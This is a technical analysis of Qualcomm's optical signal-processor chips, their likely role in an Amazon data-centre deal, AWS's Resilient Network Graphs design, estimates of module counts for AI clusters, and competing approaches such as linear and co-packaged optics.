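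The O200 can also decode the KP4 code and encode it again, so it can repair errors from the first stretch of copper before the data goes onto the fibre. A plain retimer would pass those errors along, leaving the final receiver less capacity to correct later ones. Decoding adds some delay because the chip has to wait for a complete block. The O200 also has the inner code from the draft Ethernet standard for the fibre itself.

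The O200 also has diagnostic functions. It counts corrected errors, measures the signal-to-noise ratio and reports how much clear space remains between the four signal levels, which engineers call the eye. It can also generate a known test pattern and loop data back the way it came. If a link between two switches shows too many errors, an engineer can tell the module to return a test pattern to its own switch without sending it over the fibre. If the errors persist, the fault is in the switch, the socket or the short stretch of copper. If they disappear, the engineer repeats the test from the other end. If that test is also clean, the fault is in the optics or the fibre. In a hall with tens of thousands of links, this saves a lot of walking and swapping of parts.

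The O200 also works with two older generations of equipment. Each lane can slow to 100 or 50 gigabits per second, which gives 800G or 400G over eight lanes. An operator could therefore install new modules at one end of a link and keep older equipment at the other, if the optics at both ends are also compatible. The O100 supports equipment one generation older still, which uses lanes of 25 gigabits per second with two-level signalling.

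Two smaller features help engineers who build modules and networks. Each lane can keep its own timing, so one 1.6T port can serve several slower links to different machines, whose clocks always differ slightly. A built-in crossbar can connect any incoming lane to any outgoing one, so the module's designer doesn't have to cross wires on a tiny circuit board to put the lanes in the right order.

Qualcomm lists OSFP, QSFP and XPO as module formats for the chip. The first two are the familiar finger-sized plugs, and XPO is a newer format with many more lanes. ORBIT's *TeraHop to Present Innovative Optical Connectivity Solutions for AI Data Centres* describes a 12.8-terabit XPO module from TeraHop, a module maker based in Singapore. A module with that capacity would need eight chips with the O200's capacity. Nothing indicates that TeraHop's module uses Qualcomm chips.

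### Coherent-lite and the CO400

PAM4 links, which use only the brightness of the light, work well inside a building, but dispersion limits them over longer distances. According to Marvell's *Optical DSPs*, PAM4 chips are optimized for about 500 metres, coherent-lite chips for 2 to 20 kilometres, and full coherent chips for tens to more than a thousand kilometres. These limits are not strict, and both Alphawave and Qualcomm extend PAM4 to two kilometres.

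A coherent transmitter also controls the light's phase, the position of the wave within its cycle. It combines two copies of the same wave, one a quarter of a cycle behind the other, and sets the strength of each separately. If each copy has four possible values, there are 4 × 4 = 16 combinations, and one symbol carries four bits. This scheme, called 16-QAM, amounts to two PAM4 signals on one beam.

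Light also has polarization, the direction in which the wave vibrates. Two beams of the same wavelength with perpendicular polarizations can share a fibre, and a suitable receiver can separate them. The second beam doubles the total to eight bits per symbol.

The arithmetic for the CO400 follows from that:

- At eight bits per symbol, 400 gigabits per second needs 50 billion symbols per second, before the extra bits for error correction.
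- Two wavelengths at that rate carry 800 gigabits per second.
- A PAM4 lane needs 100 billion symbols per second to carry just 200 gigabits, again before overhead.

Each wavelength in the CO400's system carries twice the data of a PAM4 lane at half the symbol rate. Halving the symbol rate alone lets the signal tolerate about four times as much dispersion. The CO400 also uses O-band wavelengths, at which ordinary fibre has very little dispersion.

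Coherent optics need a complicated receiver. Photodetectors respond only to brightness, so the receiver mixes the incoming light with light from its own steady laser, and the interference turns phase into changes in brightness. This produces four electrical signals per wavelength, two for each polarization. The fibre rotates the polarizations by an unpredictable amount, and the transmitter's and receiver's lasers never have exactly the same frequency, so the DSP has to correct for both effects continuously. It can also reverse the dispersion mathematically, which a PAM4 receiver can do only in part because measuring brightness alone discards the phase.

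Coherent-lite leaves out the parts of this processing that only long routes need. Lightwave's *TeraHop* (2026) describes an 800G module of this type. Its DSP omits the heaviest error-correcting codes and the correction for distortions that build up when strong light travels a long way through glass. It also simplifies the circuits that separate the polarizations and reverse the dispersion. The module uses much less power than full coherent optics and gives off less heat, so more modules fit in a switch. TeraHop rates its module for 10 to 40 kilometres, and that maximum is twice the limit Qualcomm gives for the CO400.

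The DSP in Qualcomm's CO400 controls the laser, so module makers can use a cheaper one. Buyers can choose a Hamming code for low delay or a stronger BCH code for poor links. Light takes about 100 microseconds to travel through 20 kilometres of fibre, so a faster code makes little difference on the longest routes, but it could matter between neighbouring buildings. The chip also has optional encryption, which is useful when fibre runs outside the building through ducts that other people can reach.

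The CO400 has the most elaborate modulation and the longest reach of Qualcomm's optical DSPs, and Deutscher called it the most advanced of them in an article on the Amazon deal. But the O200 is twice as fast, and Qualcomm makes it on a process two steps newer. Both chips output only electrical signals. The O200 drives a modulator and the CO400 steers a laser, which may be why the article describes the DSP as producing the light.

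### Matching the chips to the announcement

According to the announcement, the links are optical, extend "up to 1.6T", and are for networks within Amazon's data centers. The CU chips don't fit this description because they are for copper cables. Amazon may well be buying them too, but the release doesn't mention copper. The O100 and the CO400 are optical but stop at 800G, so they could supply the slower links that "up to" allows for. Of the five chips, only the O200 is both optical and capable of 1.6T.

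The word "within" is weaker evidence. It suggests the O chips, whose reach suits links inside a building, more than the CO400, which mainly connects buildings. But "data center networks" could also describe a campus of several buildings, and press releases are rarely worded precisely enough to settle such a small distinction.

"1.6T" doesn't strictly rule out coherent-lite. In a product brief, Alphawave Semi (2025) promoted the AW400-O, apparently the CO400's forerunner, for coherent-lite modules of 800G or 1.6T. At 400 gigabits per wavelength, a 1.6T module would need four wavelengths and, judging by the CO400's capacity, two chips. However, Qualcomm gives only 800G as the CO400's speed, and its roadmap has long-reach 1.6T links still in development for 2028.

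That roadmap comes from the slides for Qualcomm's June investor day (Qualcomm, 2026). It shows 800G parts in volume production since 2025, production of 1.6T parts increasing during 2026 and 2027, and 3.2T parts in development for 2028. Dolphin Research, which writes for investors, gives the same order in its summary of the event and says the generation that includes the O200 is due by the end of 2026. If Amazon is already receiving optical chips, they could therefore be 800G parts, with the O200 to follow.

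The slides also make it somewhat more likely that Akash Palkhiwala's remark about being "already in production" with Amazon referred to a custom chip. They appear to date the connectivity line to fiscal 2026 and the custom chips to the first quarter of fiscal 2027, the December quarter in which Palkhiwala expected the first revenue from Amazon. The evidence is weak because it's unclear from the slides whether the dates refer to first samples, shipments or revenue.

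Dolphin Research's summary adds that by June, three months before the Amazon announcement, Qualcomm had secured its first "anchor" connectivity customer among the hyperscalers, again unnamed. Amazon is an obvious candidate, but Qualcomm announced a CPU agreement with Meta on the same day, and the connectivity customer could be any of the large cloud companies.

The announcement's "future-generation solutions" may be based more on the CO400 than on the O200. At the next lane speed, PAM4 will be hard to use across a large building, so Alphawave Semi expected coherent-lite to be used inside the data center for the first time. A 3.2T successor for Amazon's longer indoor links could therefore use the CO400's type of modulation, while the shorter links stay on PAM4.

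### From the chip to the data center

A cloud company normally buys finished modules, so a DSP passes through several other companies before it carries any of Amazon's data.

Qualcomm designs the chip, and a foundry, which makes chips to other firms' designs, manufactures it. The chip is then tested. According to Flaherty, Alphawave sold its DSPs as "known good die", which are bare chips that have passed their tests but have no package. A module maker can mount them directly, which saves space in the module's cramped housing. Alphawave also offered a complete reference design for a 1.6T copper cable, so that a cable maker could start from a working layout.

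The module maker combines the DSP with lasers, modulators, detectors and control software. In Qualcomm's *Partner Quote Sheet*, Rang-Chen Yu, marketing vice president of one such company, TeraHop, said that it was working with Qualcomm on optical DSPs and that its hyperscaler customers expect strong performance and "robust critical component supplies". The endorsement is fairly mild and doesn't mention the O200 or any module on sale. TeraHop also works with other chip suppliers. It demonstrated a 1.6T module with a Marvell DSP in 2025 and, as ORBIT reported, another with an Nvidia DSP in 2026.

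Before ordering a new module in volume, a cloud company qualifies it. The details vary and are mostly private, but the general pattern is well established. Engineers plug samples into the company's own switches, connect them to modules from other makers, and count errors over days or weeks. They also vary the temperature and supply voltage, and check that the module correctly reports its condition to the software that will manage it. Separately, the module maker runs batches hot to speed up ageing, commonly for 2,000 hours (about 12 weeks).

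Heat is necessary because too few modules would fail in a short trial under ordinary conditions. If one module in a hundred fails each year, a trial of 100 modules over 12 weeks would produce 0.23 failures on average. There would probably be none, even if the true failure rate were twice as high. Accelerated tests still miss some problems, so operators tend to begin with a limited deployment and place larger orders once it has run well.

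A DSP is hard to replace once it is in use, because a different chip requires a new module design, new control software and another round of qualification. By the time that work is finished, the next generation of faster modules may be close, so a supplier that misses the start of a generation can miss most of that generation's sales. Using two brands of module doesn't protect a buyer if both contain the same DSP, since a fault or shortage in that chip would affect both. Amazon therefore has good reason to deal directly with the DSP's designer, even if it buys the modules from another company.

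### What Qualcomm might be supplying

When Alphawave launched the three families in 2025, Pialis said that a hyperscaler could take its circuit designs or chiplets (small chips that share a package with others), commission a custom chip, or buy a standard product. Qualcomm inherited all of these options, and each would leave different evidence. The other possibility is a complete module.

| Form of supply | What Qualcomm would deliver | Who would normally pay Qualcomm | What would identify it |
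|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DSP | A catalogue chip such as the O200 | The module maker | A module in AWS's data centers that contains the chip |
| Licensed design | SerDes circuits for Amazon's own chips | Amazon | Licence fees, and no Qualcomm chip in the hardware |
| Custom part | A chip or chiplet made to Amazon's requirements | Amazon | A part that other customers can't buy |
| Complete module | A finished transceiver | Amazon | Qualcomm-branded modules, and large purchases of lasers by Qualcomm |

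Standard DSPs look the most likely. Qualcomm lists them as active products, and the Amazon announcement mentions "optical DSP technologies". The announcement also separates connectivity from custom silicon, as Qualcomm (2026) did at its June launch. Qualcomm called the AI chips "customized", so it would probably have said the same of the optical products if they were custom too.

The case for a licence rests on the word "SerDes". Every DSP in the range already contains SerDes circuits, so a company selling only DSPs would not need to mention them separately. Amazon designs its own AI chips and could use Qualcomm's SerDes in them. But Alphawave was known for SerDes, and Qualcomm's marketing rarely leaves it out, so the mention may be routine marketing. The custom AI chips Qualcomm is making for Amazon will also need SerDes, whatever is inside the optical modules.

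Qualcomm's investor slides list four points at which a customer can hand over a custom chip project. The later the handover, the less design work is left for Qualcomm. At the earliest point, the customer supplies only a written specification and Qualcomm does the rest. The customer can also supply code that describes the chip's logic, a list of its gates and the connections between them, or a finished layout that is ready for the factory. According to the slides, custom projects can also expand into optics and connectivity.

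The SerDes chiplet in Lightmatter's single-fibre demonstration is an existing example of a Qualcomm optical part that is not a DSP for a pluggable module. An arrangement like this would suit a customer that wanted its optical links to start right beside its AI chip, but it would only partly fit the phrase "SerDes and optical DSP technologies".

Complete modules are the least likely fit. Qualcomm's slides summarize what it sells as circuit designs, chips, cards and racks, and its connectivity range consists of chips. By comparison, when Marvell (2024) announced an earlier five-year deal with AWS in December 2024, it listed custom AI chips, optical DSPs, DSPs for copper cables, retimers, Ethernet switch chips and optical modules for links between data centers. Qualcomm's announcement has no such list, and the only optical hardware it names is the DSP.

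## Where the links would sit in Amazon's AI clusters

Amazon's AI clusters have three kinds of link. The shortest, called scale-up links, join a group of AI chips so closely that software can treat them almost as one machine. Longer scale-out links connect those groups across a data center, and the longest links run between buildings. Neither Amazon nor Qualcomm has said which kind Qualcomm will serve.

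AWS publishes a lot about its network but rarely gives the length or material of a particular link. Outsiders have to infer both from the capabilities of copper and fibre, and the table marks which entries are inferred.

| Layer | Distance | Speed | Medium | Qualcomm part that could serve it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale-up | Up to a few metres (inferred) | Highest per chip, and doubling with Trainium4 | Probably copper (inferred) | CU200, or licensed SerDes circuits |
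| Scale-out | Up to about 300 metres | 200 gigabits per second per Trainium2 chip | Copper inside the rack (inferred), fibre beyond it | O100 or O200 |
| Between buildings | Hundreds of metres to tens of kilometres (inferred) | Probably 400G or 800G per link (inferred) | Fibre | CO400, or the O chips up to two kilometres |

### Inside a group of chips

AWS calls a closely linked group of chips an UltraServer and the links inside it NeuronLink. The Trainium2 version has 64 chips, according to *Think in Context*, Chiang's notes on a 2024 AWS keynote. These chips need far more bandwidth to one another than to the rest of the building.

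Copper probably carries most of that traffic today. *RNG* (Bernardi, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), a paper on AWS's general-purpose network, describes copper inside a rack as cheap and the optical alternative as expensive. The paper is about ordinary servers, but a laser costs the same in an AI server.

Trainium4 will make copper harder to use. AWS said at its annual re:Invent conference in December 2026 that the chip would come in scale-up groups of up to 1,152, with twice the NeuronLink bandwidth of Trainium3. The Chinese technology outlet 智东西 reported both figures in *AWS年终技术演讲炸场！自研AI芯片性能飙10倍，智能体重构云计算底座* (2026). If we guess that a rack holds 72 to 144 chips, the group fills 8 to 16 racks. A rack is about 60 centimetres wide, so a single row would be about 5 to 10 metres long, not counting the cable that runs up and down each rack.

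That is too far for plain copper at 200 gigabits per lane and at or beyond the limit for active cables. AWS could put the racks in two facing rows, run the lanes more slowly, connect only neighbouring racks directly, or use fibre for the longer runs. Haranas (2026) reported in *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote* that AWS expects the first Trainium4 UltraServers to reach production in the second half of 2027, so AWS has presumably already chosen among these options.

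If AWS stays with copper, Qualcomm's part for this layer is the CU200, which the announcement doesn't cover. Qualcomm also faces competition here from Nvidia. Nvidia says AWS is integrating Trainium4 with NVLink Fusion, which lets other companies' chips use Nvidia's scale-up links.

### Across the data center

A 1.6T optical DSP would fit most naturally in the scale-out network. AWS's scale-out network uses the Elastic Fabric Adapter (EFA), the company's own networking technology for large jobs. Converge Digest reports that a Trainium2 UltraServer has 12.8 terabits per second of EFA bandwidth, or 200 gigabits per second for each of its 64 chips.

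Two AWS figures suggest how long the links are. Bernardi and colleagues use a data center 300 metres across as their example. Chiang noted a delay of under 10 microseconds for AWS's AI network, and light travels only two kilometres through fibre in that time, even if the switches add no delay. Most of these links are therefore well within the 500 metres for which chipmakers optimize PAM4 modules.

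On 1 December 2026 AWS also introduced Nitro v7, a new generation of the card that handles networking and security in its servers. Haranas reports that it supports up to 1.6 terabits per second, four times as much as the previous card. This matches the maximum in the Qualcomm announcement, but the match is weak evidence that the two are related, because a card can reach its total through several slower ports and the cable from a server to the first switch is often copper. Dotson (2026) reports in *AWS unveils Trainium3SR to bring faster inference and introduces advances across infra* that one new general-purpose server type with Nitro v7 gets only up to 600 gigabits per second. Haranas's rundown of the keynote hardware doesn't mention Qualcomm.

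Faster cards put more traffic on the fibre between switches, from Nvidia servers as well as Trainium. AWS's new Nvidia UltraServers use the same Nitro generation, and AWS plans to install another 2 million Nvidia GPUs over two years.

Inference is also starting to depend more on this layer. AWS showed a design in which Trainium3 or Trainium4 reads the user's prompt and passes the work over EFA to Trainium3SR, a system built to generate text quickly. Graviton5, AWS's general-purpose processor, runs any software tools the model calls. The handover to Trainium3SR has to include the model's stored intermediate results for the whole prompt. If these take up 10 gigabytes for a long conversation, moving them over one 800G link takes a tenth of a second, which a user waiting for the first word might just notice. A 1.6T link would halve that time.

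A new DSP would enter a network that already includes parts from several vendors. Yu, Hayder and colleagues report in *A Continuous Improvement Model for Interconnects within Amazon Web Services Data Centers* that AWS has tens of millions of interconnects and buys modules, DSPs and switch chips from multiple vendors, so a single link can combine parts from four companies. AWS's engineers found industry specifications too slow, so they wrote their own for 400G and sent them to suppliers.

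AWS's 100G links failed four times as often as its 10G links. The 400G links would have failed seven times as often, but AWS brought that down to 1.5 times by monitoring error rates and updating the modules' firmware while they carried traffic. Much of that firmware finds the right settings for the DSP, so Qualcomm would probably have to support its chips in AWS's network for years after selling them.

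### Between buildings

AWS trains models across several data centers, according to its infrastructure overview, which does not give the distances between them. Neighbouring buildings on one campus might be a few hundred metres apart, and separate sites in a region can be tens of kilometres apart. Copper links are not viable at either distance.

The O200 could serve buildings up to two kilometres apart, and the CO400 could serve longer routes. At 20 kilometres, the delay in the fibre alone is ten times the limit Chiang noted for the AI network. Operators therefore try to keep the constant exchange of partial results inside one building and send only less frequent traffic, such as combined corrections during training, between buildings.

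### How RNG differs from a tree of switches

In May 2026 AWS published a new network design called Resilient Network Graphs (RNG). Deutscher mentioned RNG when reporting the Qualcomm deal, and Futurum's *Qualcomm Lands $60 Billion Custom Silicon and 1.6T Optics Deal with AWS* described the optical work as part of AWS's move to RNG.

Most data centers arrange their switches as a tree. Each rack's switch connects to a layer of aggregation switches, which connect to a top layer called the spine. Data for a distant rack travels up to the spine and back down. Full capacity at every level is expensive, so operators usually build less near the top and accept some congestion. RNG removes the upper layers and connects the rack switches directly to one another in a partly random pattern.

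For example, Bernardi and colleagues describe a tree for 12 racks, built from four-port switches. Two ports on each rack switch connect to servers. The racks form four groups of three, and each group has two aggregation switches above it, each with one link to one of two spine switches.

The flat version has no upper switches, and each rack switch has six ports, two for servers and four for other racks. With the racks numbered around a circle, each one connects to the racks two and three places away on either side.

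| | Tree | Flat layout |
|---|---|---|
| Switches | 12 + 8 + 2 = 22 | 12 |
| Switch ports | 88 | 72 |
| Links between switches | 24 + 8 = 32 | 24 |
| Racks reached over one link | 0 | 4 |
| Racks reached over two links | 2 | 7 |
| Racks reached over four links | 9 | 0 |
| Average path | 3.6 links | 1.6 links |

The flat switches are larger, so ports are a fairer comparison than switches, and the saving there is 18 percent.

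The flat layout also leaves less link capacity unused. In the tree, the three racks of a group have only two links to the rest of the network, even when other racks are sending little traffic, while any three racks in the flat layout have at least eight. Bernardi and colleagues calculate that when every rack sends equally to every other, the tree's top links fill up first and leave about 60 percent of the rack switches' uplink capacity unused. With the same traffic, all the servers in the flat layout can send at full speed, and the busiest links are about 91 percent full.

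Twelve racks are few enough to wire by a fixed plan. Mathematicians have long known that for thousands of racks, a random pattern comes close to the best possible. Singla and colleagues proposed such networks in *Jellyfish* (2011), but they moved the switches out of the racks to a central spot to simplify the cabling. That would have replaced the cheap copper in every rack with optics. RNG leaves the switches in the racks, so ordinary servers at AWS still use copper within the rack and fibre beyond it.

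### Shuffling the fibres

AWS uses a sealed, unpowered box called a ShuffleBox because technicians can't reliably wire thousands of switches at random by hand. In the published design, a switch splits each 400G port into four 100G lanes, each with its own pair of fibres. The four pairs enter the box together and each leaves in a different direction, so one port can link a switch to four others.

AWS routes data with a method called Spraypoint, which first sends each stream to a randomly chosen neighbouring switch and then steers it through waypoints around the destination. In a simulated network of 1,000 switches with 64 links each, Spraypoint found more than 50 separate paths between almost every pair of switches, while a conventional method that uses the eight shortest paths typically found five.

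These detours use up most of the savings in distance. According to Bernardi and colleagues' formula, about 81 percent of the paths in a network of that size have four links, the same as in a three-layer tree, and about 19 percent have fewer. The large drop in path length in the 12-rack example therefore doesn't carry over to a network of that size, and AWS mainly saves on switches.

The ShuffleBox sends the lanes from one module to different switches, so a DSP that times each lane separately, as the O200 does, would be useful. The extra connectors also lose some light, but Bernardi and colleagues found that the loss was within the margins of ordinary modules. They disable any path with more than seven connectors. A 1.6T module could in principle give a switch eight neighbours instead of four, but AWS hasn't announced such a version.

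### What AWS measured

| Effect of RNG | Result | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Switches needed | 9 to 45 percent fewer | Calculation, against trees of equal worst-case capacity |
| Throughput | Up to 30 percent higher, but lower in some cases | Simulation of 960 racks |
| Speed of real applications | Same as the tree | Tests on live networks |
| Wrongly connected cables | Under 1.5 percent | Experience on live networks |
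| Power for network equipment | 40 percent lower | AWS's expectation |

The saving in switches is smallest, about 9 percent, when the tree has full capacity at every level, and largest when the tree can carry only about a third of the peak load. AI training networks tend to be built close to full capacity, so they would gain least.

The tree had higher throughput in some of the simulations. When fewer than a tenth of the racks were exchanging data as a group, its throughput was 5 to 10 percent higher. When racks sent data only in pairs, the tree did better until about 40 percent of them were active. AWS accepts this because its ordinary customers rarely make every server in a rack transmit at once, as a training job does.

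The reliability argument rests mostly on the layout. In the 12-rack tree, losing one of the two spine switches halves the capacity between most racks, while no single switch in a flat network is that important. Rodger (2026) reports in *The radical network redesign that led AWS to forge a more resilient*, an article published by Amazon, that AWS also simulated hundreds of thousands of failure scenarios.

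The 40 percent figure for power also comes from Rodger's article, which describes it as a reduction AWS "expects" against its previous design. InfoQ (2026) also called the figure projected, while Futurum wrote that AWS claims the design cuts power by roughly that much. InfoQ also gives a 69 percent reduction in networking devices, well above the 45 percent maximum reported by Bernardi and colleagues. The two device figures may differ because AWS compared RNG with its own older network in one case and with an equivalent tree in the other.

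AWS began rolling out RNG in Spain and Germany in 2025 and planned to use it in most of its data centers during 2026. AWS kept its existing switches, fibre and optical modules.

### Why RNG may not involve AI chips

The connection Futurum draws between RNG and the Qualcomm deal is weaker than it appears, because InfoQ describes RNG as the default for most new AWS data centers without GPUs. In *Amazon Thinks the Future of Data Centers Depends on a Technical Problem*, Matt Rehder, AWS's vice president of network engineering, said that AI training traffic is centrally coordinated and doesn't "approximate a random graph". Bernardi and colleagues leave large-scale AI training to future work because it may need a special layout with islands of high local capacity.

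Qualcomm's optics could still go into RNG buildings, because the release is worded broadly enough to cover a hall of ordinary web servers. But RNG would reduce the order. The number of modules scales with the number of switches, so a building that needs 30 percent fewer switches needs roughly 30 percent fewer modules for the same servers.

### The fibre from Corning

Amazon announced its agreement with Corning on 8 June 2026. Corning will supply fibre, cable and connectors for AWS data centers in the United States, according to Optics and Photonics News' *Corning and Amazon Strike Multibillion-Dollar Deal*. The companies put the value at several billion dollars without giving an exact sum. SiliconANGLE's *Amazon inks multibillion-dollar optical manufacturing deal with Corning* (2026) reported that Corning will spend part of the money on expanding its factories in North Carolina, which should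 create 1,000 manufacturing jobs. Corning's products include cables that run between the floors of a data center and cables for server rooms.

The agreement shows that AWS expects to install much more fibre, but it is little help in working out where Qualcomm's links would sit, because the same strand can connect web servers or AI chips. It can also carry 400G today and 1.6T once the modules are changed, and operators often keep fibre through several generations of electronics.

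### How many modules a large cluster needs

Amazon puts Project Rainier, a cluster it built with the AI company Anthropic, at more than 500,000 Trainium2 chips. AWS hasn't published the number of optical modules in it, but a rough estimate is possible with a few assumptions:

- Each of 500,000 chips has 200 gigabits per second of scale-out bandwidth, or 100 million gigabits per second in total.
- The switches form a three-layer tree with full capacity at every level, so there are two layers of links between switches.
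- Servers connect to their first switch by copper, and every other link is fibre with a module at each end.

With 800G modules, each layer needs 125,000 links. Each link uses two modules, so two layers need 500,000 modules, or one per chip.

| Module speed | Basic estimate | Half capacity in the top layer | Fibre from the server too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400G | 1,000,000 | 750,000 | 1,500,000 |
| 800G | 500,000 | 375,000 | 750,000 |
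| 1.6T | 250,000 | 187,500 | 375,000 |

The real number could easily be outside this range. Project Rainier may consist of several smaller networks with less bandwidth between them, and the estimate leaves out spares, storage and links between buildings. Converge Digest reports that AWS's largest cluster design can grow beyond 1.6 million accelerators. At the same bandwidth per chip, a cluster of 1.6 million would need about 1.6 million 800G modules.

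AWS's purchases are at least consistent with numbers of this size. 智东西 reported from re:Invent that in a typical week of 2026 AWS added tens of thousands of AI accelerators and hundreds of thousands of optical components. Even 200,000 components a week would be more than 10 million a year. But "optical components" may include cables and connectors as well as modules, and AWS's ordinary servers use some of them.

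Faster modules may not reduce the number a cluster needs. If future chips get four times the scale-out bandwidth, the same fourfold increase as from Nitro v6 to v7, a cluster that moves from 400G to 1.6T modules will still need a million of them.

All these figures are for scale-out. Suppose AWS also used pluggable optics for scale-up, and each chip had 8 terabits per second of scale-up bandwidth, a round number chosen for illustration. Each chip would need ten 1.6T modules, five at each end of its links, compared with half a module per chip for scale-out in the basic estimate. A group of 1,152 chips would need 11,520 modules. Few operators would want to power and cool that many. For links this short and dense, engineers are trying to put the optics inside the chip package instead.

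## Optical designs that shrink or remove the signal processor

The DSP uses roughly half the power of a 1.6T optical module, so engineers have good reason to reduce or eliminate it. They can remove half of it, remove all of it and have the chips at the ends of the link do its work, or move the optics so close to those chips that little of that work is needed. Neither company has described the "future-generation solutions" in the Amazon agreement, so they could include any of these designs.

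### A DSP on one side only

An ordinary DSP cleans up the data in both directions. In linear receive optics (LRO), also called transmit-retimed optics, the module uses a DSP only for outgoing data, so the signal still enters the fibre clean. At the far end, an amplifier passes the incoming signal, including its noise, over copper to the switch or AI chip. That chip's SerDes has to correct the damage from both the fibre and the copper.

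Using a DSP only on the transmit side saves about a third of the module's power. Marvell promises that its transmit-only DSP, Ara T, will cut power by more than 35 percent. The Chinese module maker Eoptolink claimed a saving of about 30 percent for a 1.6T module, according to Converge Digest's *Eoptolink Demos 1.6T LRO Optical Transceivers* (2025). Credo, an American chipmaker, says its DSP allows LRO modules that use less than 15 watts, Converge Digest reports.

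Marvell recommends Ara T for links of 5 to 500 metres and full DSPs for longer links inside a data center. This is probably in part because the longer links need the inner error-correcting code, which the receiving module's DSP normally decodes.

LRO modules fit fairly easily into existing networks. In *Linear Pluggable Optics* (2026), Ramachandra and Rezaie, engineers at Celestial AI and Cisco, note that the transmitter can still meet the IEEE standard, so it can send to another vendor's module. They consider LRO a better choice for 1.6T than modules with no DSP, partly because the first 1.6T modules with full DSPs needed more than 30 watts and were hard to cool. Newer modules run cooler, which weakens that reason. The receiver is the weak point, because the same module may work well in a switch with short copper traces but poorly in one with long traces.

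### Linear pluggable optics

Linear pluggable optics (LPO) remove the DSP. The module keeps its laser, modulator, photodetector and amplifiers, with some simple analog equalization, and the SerDes in the switches or AI chips does the remaining signal processing. Nothing retimes the signal along the way, so noise and jitter from the first stretch of copper travel through the fibre and add to the distortion from the second stretch.

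The copper must therefore be much better. According to Semtech's *AI Data Center Basics* (2026), the OIF's specification for these links aims for a loss of 22 dB at each port. Qualcomm's O200 tolerates 40 dB on its electrical side. The two figures may not cover exactly the same path, but an 18 dB difference is a factor of about 60 in signal power. Semtech, which sells chips for LPO modules, acknowledges that high losses or strong reflections may still require a DSP.

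Semtech targets about 10 watts for a 1.6T LPO module, compared with 23 to 25 watts for one with a full DSP. It also estimates that LPO would save about 500 watts in the modules of a 512-port switch, but its per-module figures imply a larger saving. If each port runs at 200 gigabits per second, the switch needs 64 modules, which would save 830 to 960 watts in total. The switch's SerDes would do extra work, which may use up some of either saving.

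LPO also reduces latency by removing the DSP. Credo specifies a delay of less than 40 nanoseconds for its DSP, about the time light takes to travel eight metres through fibre. This delay is considerable on a link between neighbouring racks but negligible on one that crosses a building.

Finding the cause of a fault is a larger problem for a buyer like AWS. With DSPs, engineers can test each stretch of the link separately. An LPO link is one continuous analog path through equipment from several vendors, and a module tuned for one switch may perform badly in another. AWS fixed links through module firmware at 400G, but it could do less of this with LPO because more of the tuning would have to happen in the switch.

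Eoptolink offers 800G LPO modules in volume, and some Juniper and Arista switches support them. But Ramachandra and Rezaie cite a forecast by the research firm Cignal AI that 800G LPO would get only a small share of the market, because operators had already designed their data centers around DSPs. They add that 200-gigabit lanes make it harder to get the SerDes and the module to work together. Moving to 400-gigabit lanes would presumably make this harder still.

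### Co-packaged optics

Co-packaged optics (CPO) replace the plug-in module with optical engines in the same package as the switch chip. Each engine contains the modulators, photodetectors and supporting electronics. The copper between the chip and the optics is so short that the switch's SerDes can drive the engine without a separate DSP.

Heat harms lasers, so designers often keep them outside the package. In 2026 Coherent demonstrated a 6.4-terabit engine that sits in a socket and takes its light from a separate laser module, according to Fibre Systems. A technician should therefore be able to replace a worn-out laser, and perhaps the engine, without discarding the switch.

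In tests at Meta, CPO used 65 percent less power for optics than pluggable modules, according to Broadcom (2025), which makes the CPO equipment. The same reduction would bring a 24-watt module down to about 8 watts, slightly less than Semtech's target for LPO.

Reliability is harder to judge. Broadcom reported that many 400G ports ran for a combined one million hours without a link flap, a brief loss of connection. Converge Digest says Meta ran these tests in a laboratory at high temperature. It also says Micas Networks reported four million such hours for a switch with Broadcom's optics during trials with large cloud companies and equipment makers.

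A million hours is only 114 years of operation for one port. If one port in a hundred failed each year, the chance of no failures in that time would still be about one in three. Over four million hours, the chance falls to about one in a hundred, so the Micas result is much stronger evidence. Neither test covers the years of ageing that equipment goes through in an ordinary data center.

When an engine fails, many links can fail with it. The Micas switch has eight engines that each carry 6.4 terabits per second, so one engine serves sixteen 400G ports, or an eighth of the switch. Drew Alduino of Meta calls this the "blast radius". He reported 15 million device-hours without a CPO failure that technicians couldn't service, but Converge Digest quotes him as saying Meta still had to decide whether to deploy the technology at scale.

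Buyers also have a commercial reason to hesitate. A company that uses pluggable modules can make several suppliers compete for its orders, whereas a co-packaged switch usually comes with its optics. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, expects total cost, reliability and the bargaining power of equipment vendors to decide whether operators adopt CPO in scale-out networks. AWS buys modules and DSPs from several vendors, so it would lose more choice than most buyers if it adopted CPO.

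Suppliers are working on these problems. Lightmatter has introduced a detachable fibre connector that loses less than 1.5 dB (about 29 percent of the light) and has proposed open specifications for CPO that works across vendors. APNIC's *Co-Packaged Optics* (2025) called the move to CPO switches inevitable because of the power savings, but noted that Andy Bechtolsheim, Arista's co-founder, still preferred LPO. Operators who choose LPO give up little of the power saving and can still replace a faulty module by hand.

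### Photonic Fabric

Optics are harder to fit beside an AI chip than beside a switch chip because stacks of fast memory already crowd the AI chip's edges, where its data connections normally leave. Celestial AI, an American startup founded in 2020, designed Photonic Fabric to avoid those edges. It puts the optical and electrical parts in a chiplet that can be stacked with the AI chip, so data can pass directly between the chiplet and the chip's interior. Fibres then carry the data to a switch with chiplets of its own. The freed edge space can hold more memory.

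Marvell announced in December 2025 that it would buy Celestial AI and completed the purchase on 2 February 2026 (Marvell, 2026). It paid about $3.25 billion up front in cash and shares, and will pay up to $2.25 billion more in shares if Celestial AI meets revenue targets.

Marvell says the chiplet carries 16 terabits per second, ten times as much as a 1.6T port. The earlier example of 1,152 AI chips, each with 8 terabits per second of scale-up bandwidth, would need 11,520 pluggable modules. With Photonic Fabric, it would need 1,728 chiplets, one for each AI chip and 576 for the switches, assuming the switch chiplets are used at full capacity.

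Heat is a particular problem because a large AI chip can draw several kilowatts, and the operating wavelength of some compact modulators shifts as the silicon warms. Marvell says Photonic Fabric stays stable enough to sit directly against such a chip, and considers this a major advantage over its competitors.

Marvell also says the technology is more than twice as power-efficient as copper. It gives no energy-per-bit figure and doesn't say which kind of copper link it used for the comparison. Beating an active cable, which has signal processors in its plugs, would be less impressive than beating a plain one.

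Marvell expected significant revenue to begin in the second half of its fiscal 2028, roughly August 2027 to January 2028, and to reach an annual rate of $1 billion a year later. If sales grow steadily, they would total about $1 billion by the end of fiscal 2029. That would meet the first revenue target of $500 million, but revenue would have to exceed $2 billion for the sellers to earn the full extra payment.

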